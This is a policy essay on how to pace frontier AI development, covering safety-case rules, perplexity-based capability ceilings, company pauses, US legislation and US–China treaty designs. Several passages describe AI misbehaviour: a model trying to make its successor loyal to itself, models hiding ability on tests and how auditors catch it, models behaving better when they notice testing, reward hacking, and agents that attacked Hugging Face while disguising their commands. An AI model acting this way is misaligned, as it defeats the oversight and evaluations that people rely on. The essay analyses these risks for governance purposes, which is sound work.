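Waits and caps slow every model, including those that would have been safe. A more selective rule would let development continue at full speed until a model reached a dangerous level of ability, and then block that model unless the company had safeguards adequate to the danger. For instance, before running a model that can hack as well as OpenAI's did in July, a company might have to show that its monitoring reliably catches attempts to break out of a test environment. Amodei favours this approach. The legislation he outlines would let the government stop the training, internal use or commercial release of frontier models that presented an unacceptable risk to the public.

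The power over internal use matters most for pacing. If a law only kept new models off the market, a company could still use them to build better ones. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, though it notes that American regulation seems to be heading towards them.

The AI Futures Project agrees that a rule tying permission to safety would be best if governments could make it work. If a company catches its model trying to make the next one loyal to itself, cutting research compute is a clumsy response. The company should take the model out of service until it understands the problem, and such a rule gives it a reason to. The rule also rewards companies for choosing less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in text people can read.

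The Project's ideal version would have outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and require it to stay below a limit. As an illustration, the Project supposes that AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly, and that careful regulation in the United States alone could reduce this to 40% without letting China get ahead. With three frontier companies, that gives a limit of about 1% per company per month, which would add up to a 40% risk in about 17 months. The Project accepts that this limit is enormously high, since American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. It also doubts that companies could easily meet it.

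Lifland nevertheless disagrees with Amodei about relying on safeguards to set the pace now, and the Project has published a separate post against it. The main difficulty is that nobody can yet measure the risk well. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and someone has to judge whether the argument succeeds. A monthly limit would require numerical estimates, and METR's published risk assessments contain none. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and the Project thinks it is hard to build an institution that can withstand the pressure. A government could also use these judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute cap applies to everyone equally and makes cheating easier to prove.

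Even honest assessors could miss some harms and benefits, because a company's risk this month does not include the harm done if a rival steals its model and uses it carelessly, and it gives little credit for alignment research that will help in two years. The Project also worries that a weak system of safety cases could displace rules that are cruder but harder to game.

A company could game a threshold by training its model to do badly on the tests that would trigger the rule, or the model might hold back without being trained to. Auditors can train a copy of the model on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and have AI search the company's records for signs that staff trained the model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks these checks would probably catch most attempts to hide skill at AI research.

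The Project makes the stronger case about what should set the pace in 2027. An accountant can dispute a compute share, but whether a safeguard is adequate for a model nobody fully understands is still largely a matter of opinion. That is no reason, however, to deny governments the power to block a model. Lifland supports giving them that power, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

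### Ceilings on capability and the perplexity dispute

A ceiling on AI capability would apply to all developers at once, and none could pass it until the field as a whole had learned to control more capable systems. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal on November 30, 2026. The Next Web reported that they wanted companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

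A ceiling needs a unit of measurement. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Suppose a model reads two words of an unfamiliar text, having given the first a probability of one half and the second one eighth. The product is one sixteenth, and its square root is one quarter. The model's perplexity is the inverse, 4, so on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave both words a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which falls from 1.39 to 0.69 in this example.

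OpenAI measures how well its models predict its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model whose mathematical results astonished OpenAI's staff in 2026 about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the newest of these models 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

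Small changes in perplexity have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki thinks it is worth watching because those changes are hard to predict. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. As soon as 2027, AI might also start producing breakthroughs in pretraining as fast as it has recently produced them in mathematics, and Pachocki doubts that monitoring could keep up. Developers would therefore commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

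Altman backed the proposal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. In comments collected by Mowshowitz, Cotra called perplexity a natural basis for limits and urged other companies to publish their figures. Microsoft soon published a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model.

That comparison worked only because OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, each contains about twice as much information to predict, so the log-perplexity doubles even though the model is no worse. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes would fix this, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. A company could also get around a limit by training on data unlike the test text, so that its score understated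 its model's ability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool and welcomes the openness, but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, where higher is better:

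| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, at almost the same loss. In Kaplan's view, loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

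Kaplan also fears that a perplexity limit could lead to more reward hacking, because companies unable to pretrain better models would do more reinforcement learning on weaker ones. Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour give this some support. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists scores that improve with the size of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But larger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested, as Kaplan points out, and may behave better for that reason.

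A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training compute, which might have sounded strict a year earlier, would also have stopped few of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Most of them, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that to train.

Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, which tests the finished model, with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results, and companies would have to wait before using each new model to develop its successor. These measurements track the danger more directly, but companies can game them too, and they come late because a model must be finished before the index can test it. By contrast, a company can follow the loss during pretraining and stop the run before anyone has used the model.

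Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone, and listed among its weaknesses that it doesn't capture the effects of later training. A sensible ceiling could use both kinds of measurement. Every developer would have to stop and examine its model at a set loss, and tests of the finished model would decide whether it may continue. Choosing that loss is a harder problem. No text is perfectly predictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the minimum, smaller and smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit that is off by 0.01 could matter a great deal. Pachocki has not named a number for the first limit.

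## What one company or one country can do alone

A company can slow down without waiting for its rivals or a law. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026, though only for parts of their work. Two members of Congress want the whole country to stop.

### What companies have held back

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was not sure the model was safe. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic's delay did not hold back the boom that followed.

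The companies that paused in 2026 had far stronger models, but they too stopped only part of what they were doing.

| Pause | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Until its successors went on sale, by the summer | Training, and use by selected organizations |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | Work on one family of research models, and the largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Unclear | Other research and product releases |
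| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of the next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for releases | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown the potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security.

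OpenAI's interruption followed the Hugging Face incident in July. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the company said no model planned for upcoming release was involved. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, until it has better controls. Several outside experts believed the incident may have met that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote, and because the policy is voluntary, nobody else could settle the question.

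Anthropic's November delay is the best documented of the three. The company moved the start of pretraining to January and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, however, expects it to delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

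### The competitive trap

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each scores the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If B races, A still does better by racing, because it gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although both would have preferred to slow down together and get 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, since each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps it.

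The heads of some companies describe different preferences. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, collects several of their statements. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If they mean it, they would score slowing down together at 4 and racing ahead of a cautious rival at 3.

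With that small change in preferences, a company wants to slow down as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, then slowing down is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better once p is above one half. Trust gets harder to establish as the number of companies grows. If five rivals decide independently and a single one racing is enough to spoil the arrangement, the company has to be about 87% sure that each one will slow down.

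Companies with the first set of preferences need penalties, while those with the second mostly need a reliable way to see what the others are doing. Outsiders can't be sure which set a company has, because any company can say "we would stop if they did" without having to stop while the others carry on.

Amodei thinks a company can also improve other companies' incentives by setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such cases, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This could work well for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing risk reports. It is less likely to persuade companies to give up a lead of several months, because recruits and customers are also drawn to the company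 with the best model.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

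The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later had more than 1,300. According to an early count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Many senior people signed, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Musk's company was the only notable absence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

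Mowshowitz attributes this breadth of support to careful wording. People could sign if they thought the world should be able to slow down, even if they doubted that it would ever need to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The letter is therefore good evidence that people close to the work are worried, but much weaker evidence that their employers would accept a slowdown once the tools for one existed.

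### Whether these pledges serve the companies that make them

A company in the lead can gain from rules that slow everyone down, because rivals get fewer chances to catch up and newcomers have to pay for auditors and lawyers that a large company can easily afford. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result of an August meeting between the White House and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clarify how the White House would regulate frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

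The timing of Anthropic's delay also raised the suspicion that the company had a commercial motive. It had gone public on November 19, in the largest initial public offering on record, and announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A reputation for caution may well be valuable to a company that sells to banks and hospitals.

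But Anthropic had already collected its $81 billion, so the rise in its share price added nothing to the proceeds, though it made existing shareholders richer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei says the setbacks in launching models have been costly. One day's share price is also weak evidence of why investors were buying. If investors do reward caution, the trap is weaker than it appears in the payoff table, and that would be good news whatever Anthropic's motives were.

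A rule's design is a better guide to whom it helps than the motives behind it, which are hard to establish. A waiting period or compute cap that covers only the most capable models burdens the leading companies most and leaves small developers alone. Requiring an expensive audit of every developer would protect the leading companies.

### The dispute over stopping alone

Some campaigners think an AI company should stop development even if all its rivals continue. Scott Alexander supports a global pause but argues against this strategy, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in his post *Against SURA*. As he defines it, SURA means that companies run by people who take the dangers of misaligned AI seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do. It also means that employees who share the concern should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a country whose government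 shares it should ban or heavily restrict AI even if other countries race ahead.

As Mowshowitz summarizes the argument in his reply, a coordinated global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of surviving lies in the fallback, in which the race continues and the more careful developers try to get everyone through it. On this view, the fallback goes better if people who understand the danger work at the leading companies, because if they all leave, the people who worry least will build superintelligence. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of the fallback would have at least a 90% chance of working.

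Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for the fallback and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that unilateral stops damage the fallback much, except in extreme forms. When people resign and explain why, the public and politicians take notice, and he thinks that on balance this probably helps the fallback as well as the pause. He also denies that there is a consensus for SURA, since few people hold the full version. His moral objection is that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway.

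Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, criticized Alexander's optimism about the fallback, calling it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Whether a careful company should leave the race depends largely on how much more dangerous the race becomes without it and how much its departure raises the chance of a general pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% if the company stays, 30% if it leaves and the others continue, and 5% if everyone pauses, and that there will be no general pause unless the company leaves. If its leaving brings about a general pause with probability p, the risk becomes 5% × p + 30% × (1 − p). Leaving therefore lowers the risk if p is more than 20%.

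A one-in-five chance of a pause is a lot to expect from one company's exit. But if the company is no safer than its rivals, leaving does not make the race more dangerous, and even a tiny chance of a pause is enough to justify it. Much of the argument is therefore about whether Anthropic in particular makes the race safer. The same comparison applies to an employee who is thinking of quitting, though one person's departure has a much smaller effect on both the danger and the chance of a pause. An alignment researcher whom the company could not easily replace has a stronger reason to stay than an engineer who makes its models more capable.

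A company also has options between stopping alone and racing. It could name the rivals it is worried about, commit to stop when they do, and let inspectors in now to make the commitment believable. The company would lose little influence over the race, and it would test whether those rivals meant what they said about pausing together.

### What national law could add

A law can change the payoffs for every developer in the country at once. In the table above, a penalty of more than one point for racing makes slowing down the better choice, whatever the other company does.

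The US government has already held back frontier models without passing a new law. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found similar capabilities in it. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. They limited who could use the models and did not restrict training, but they show how quickly the government can act.

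Four approaches to regulating frontier development were under discussion in early December 2026.

| Approach | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nobody; auditors and company boards check compliance | Signed in September, with its first deadlines on December 31 |
| Amodei's five principles | Frontier developers | Government agencies, with help from organizations they license | An outline, with no bill |
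| Sanders and Casar bill | Anyone building superintelligence, and developers of advanced AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with criminal penalties | In committee in both chambers |
| Institute for Progress's if-then approach | Companies whose automated research passes a set danger point | The federal government, through incentives | A think tank's proposal |

President Trump signed the White House accord on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into systems they should not, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor examines it, and a board committee oversees all of this. Hindustan Times'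 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the meeting but did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't binding in any other way. It also sets no limits on capabilities or speed, so a company could comply fully and still train models as fast as it liked. Still, at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, should report on AI's risks and opportunities at about the same time, since it has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces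 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Amodei's principles are risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. They go beyond the accord mainly by letting regulators block a model. A company would also have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as Mathur describes. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. The hard parts, such as what counts as an unacceptable risk and who decides, still have to be drafted.

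**The Sanders and Casar bill.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It is the only one of the four that would stop frontier training immediately. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their earlier summary, described a ban on systems that merely match humans across a broad range of tasks, which sounds more like AGI. The bill would ban AI that exceeds people in most domains, or that could devise and execute a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power.

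The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the new department's secretary could adjust every year. That is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty but about a fiftieth of the largest runs for which Epoch AI has published estimates. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach it in a month. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Taken literally, this would prevent a company from correcting a dangerous fault by retraining a model already in use, so the bill would need an exception for safety repairs.

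*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once the department had a full staff and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. The pause's length would depend heavily on who was president. A president who favoured the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while an opponent could end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules.

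Under the bill, people who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorization to operate. The department could also order a dangerous system taken offline or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some existing models arguably qualify. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, disguised some of the commands they ran. Depending on how officials read the clause, the ban could cover products people now use every day.

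Despite this, several employees of AI companies support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised its sponsors but wants "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make seeking such agreements US policy, but the pause would take effect even without them.

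Fist, Khan and colleagues propose an if-then approach, in which the government would act only once automated research passes a danger point set in advance. People who disagree about how soon that will happen can still agree on the rule, and little is lost if the danger never comes. But someone has to notice when a company passes the danger point, and incentives may be too weak to sway a company that believes it is about to win.

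These approaches could be combined. Auditors hired under the accord could collect the measurements that an if-then law would need, and a regulator with the powers Amodei describes could act on them. The bill's pause would give an unprepared government time to set this up, but it would start using up America's lead immediately.

### How long the American lead would last

An American halt would stop the leading companies, but Chinese developers could continue until they caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that this would take around six months. A year later, Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Both figures are judgments by people who follow the field closely, and Amodei has an interest in keeping the lead. On tests of general ability, the best Chinese open-weight models are only three to four months behind, but these results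 leave out unreleased models on both sides.

A lead in months measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can be quite different from how long the follower needs to catch up. Suppose the best American models can handle 27-hour tasks, as METR estimated in November, and that length has been doubling every 3.6 months. A developer six months behind can then handle tasks of about eight and a half hours.

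| Lead at the start of the halt | Time to catch up at the American pace | Time to catch up if horizons double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 23 months |

Chinese developers might be slower than American ones because they have fewer advanced chips. They could also be faster while catching up, since they could train on the output of American models that were still on sale, but this would stop helping once they caught up. Theft of model weights could end the American lead immediately, so Anthropic's work on protecting its weights matters to any plan for a pause.

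The United States could also use up its lead more gradually, by slowing down instead of halting. If American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept up the full American pace, a six-month lead would last a year. The total delay would still be only six months, because the American companies would do six months' worth of full-speed work over that year. Slowing down gives researchers new models to study and diplomats more time before China catches up. A halt prevents American companies from building more dangerous models while it lasts, and sends other governments a clearer signal.

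If the United States halted development on its own, it would eventually have to resume, fall behind, or reach an agreement with China. A halt of six months to a year could be worthwhile if the country used it to fix known safety problems and negotiate. A permanent halt would be hard to defend while China continued, since a superintelligence built in China would threaten Americans as much as one built at home.

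### Public support and Congress

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8% said it is developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026).

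Neither question asked people what they would give up. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban that might let China take the lead, or care more about prices and jobs when voting. In the November elections, roughly 45 local ballot measures dealt with data centres, and voters passed about 33 that restricted them, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes give politicians a reason to be tough on AI companies, but not a mandate to stop frontier research.

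President Trump is the largest obstacle. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the United Nations in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and he has ordered federal agencies to do the same, which makes it harder to publicly debate a ban on superintelligence in the narrower sense. Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

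Congress was also divided when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Republicans controlled both chambers, and lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Landes reports that Democrats have since won both chambers, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from its first day in control.

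Any bill that has not passed by early January expires with the old Congress, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoed a ban, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Unless he changes his mind, a mandatory halt before 2029 would need many Republican votes.

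## Reaching an agreement between the United States and China

If only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up within months. If China halted too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to reach the frontier, according to Scher and colleagues. Most plans therefore start with these two countries, which would then bring in the rest. Countries that joined could get security guarantees and access to computing facilities, and those that refused would face sanctions. The two countries also have great leverage over the supply of advanced AI chips. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the few companies able to design or make these chips are all in the United States, China, or places that depend on one of them.

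Taiwan complicates an agreement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear diplomacy. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

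### What each side would gain and give up

Under an agreement, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose its companies' secrets. Scher and colleagues list both among the drawbacks of their own proposal. In return, the United States would avoid the risk that a superintelligence turns on the country that built it or gives one person control of that country. Nuclear weapons never posed these dangers to their owners. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo notes that a country's warheads are extremely unlikely to explode by accident and that no president could use them to become a dictator at home.

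In theory, China has more to gain, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. But it would give up the chance to overtake the United States later, perhaps with its own chips, and it would have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres that may also do military work.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that two countries facing a common danger must still agree on who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects military sites. The terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to repel Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

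### When racing is the better choice

A simple example shows how danger affects the value of a race to each government. Suppose each government scores finishing first at 100, finishing second at 20 and a catastrophe at 0, and the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first. A race without danger is worth 84 to the United States (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) and 36 to China. A chance d that the race ends in catastrophe multiplies both figures by 1 − d.

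Suppose an agreement that left the two countries level would be worth 60 to each. China would sign even if it saw no danger, since 60 is more than 36. The United States would sign only if 84 × (1 − d) were less than 60, which happens when the danger is above 29%. A closer race would make the United States easier to persuade. If its chance of finishing first fell to 60%, a danger of 12% would be enough.

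The terms don't have to be equal. Racing is worth 120 × (1 − d) to the two countries together, where d is the danger, and agreeing is worth 120, so any danger leaves a gain to divide. If the danger is 10%, both sides gain from any deal worth between about 76 and 88 to the United States, with the rest going to China. Friedman is right that fear alone does not settle the terms, but it does widen the range that both sides could accept. Trust is the harder problem, because a deal worth 80 to the United States and 40 to China would require Beijing to accept second place in writing and believe that no future American president would exploit it.

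The choice is more complicated because a country could sign the equal deal and then secretly try to build superintelligence. If its rival finds out, the deal collapses and the race resumes. If its rival doesn't, the cheater builds superintelligence first, but runs the same risk of catastrophe as in an open race. The table shows how likely detection has to be before each country does better by keeping the deal than by cheating.

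| Danger of catastrophe | Detection needed to keep the United States honest | Detection needed to keep China honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Would not sign | 63% |
| 10% | Would not sign | 52% |
| 20% | Would not sign | 39% |
| 30% | 89% | 22% |
| 35% | 48% | 12% |
| 40% or more | None | None |

At a danger of 30%, only near-certain detection deters the United States, because detection would just return it to a race it expects to win. If a detected cheater also lost 20 points, through sanctions or the loss of data centres, a 32% chance of detection would be enough. Once the danger reaches 40%, a country does worse by cheating even if nobody notices, because its own superintelligence is too likely to destroy it.

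Each country also has to worry about being the only one that keeps its word. If the danger is 35%, the United States would get a payoff of about 55 from racing, 60 from a deal that both sides kept, and 13 from a deal on which China cheated undetected. It should therefore sign only if it thinks the chance of undetected Chinese cheating is below about 11%.

The scores are invented, but they show why people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about a treaty. With these scores, the United States would not sign an equal deal if it accepted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. At that level of danger, both countries should sign and neither should want to cheat.

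### Three designs for a deal

MIRI's draft agreement would stop AI progress for as long as necessary. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let both countries advance together at a controlled speed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a conditional treaty that would not restrict development until AI came close to escaping human control.

| | MIRI's agreement | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
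|---|---|---|---|
| When limits begin | In stages, as political will grows | 2029 in the scenario | When loss of control is near |
| Who runs it | A US–China council and a technical body | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify | National AI safety institutes judge when to stop |
| Main penalty | Sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects | Loss of data centres built after the deal | Mostly left to the signatories |
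| Planned length | Potentially decades | Superintelligence in 2040 | Until training is safe |

Under MIRI's proposed agreement, the United States and China would be the first two members of an executive council, which could add others later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body. The body's director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency the director-general could tighten the limits on training, chips or research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Parties outside the council could join its debates by invitation but could not vote.

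These vetoes are probably necessary to get the two powers to join, but they could also protect a violator. The council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites a country has not declared. If the consensus rule covers these, either power could block a search of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

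Countries outside the agreement would not get AI chips or the equipment to make them. If that failed to stop a forbidden project, members would try diplomacy and sanctions, then any other measures that might "disrupt, slow, or impede" it. To build political will, Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the more demanding parts later, much as arms control developed.

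In the interview, Kokotajlo sets out four principles for the deal in Plan A. Governments would slow AI research to a steady pace, require companies to publish how they train their models, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the arrangement reversible. The United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top experts. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

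Plan A's deadline comes partly from the threat of secret projects. Plan A assumes that each side will hide as many chips as it can, about 1.5% of its total, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so it aims to finish before then. MIRI's draft has no deadline, which gives more time to alignment researchers but also to secret projects.

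MIRI's design would forbid scientists to publish methods that make general-purpose AI more capable, while Plan A would require companies to publish them. Openness makes a dangerous project easier to spot and reassures the country that is behind. But it also lets anyone with hidden chips use every improvement, and it gives China the algorithms that Friedman expects Washington to withhold.

The scenario's designers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress draws heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Regulating first would also let the United States show good faith without waiting for China.

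Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, outlined a **conditional treaty** in 2024. Countries would sign now and promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders if people were about to lose control of AI. The safety institutes that several governments have set up would decide when that moment had come. This is the easiest of the three designs to accept, because a government that thinks superintelligence is far off gives up very little by signing.

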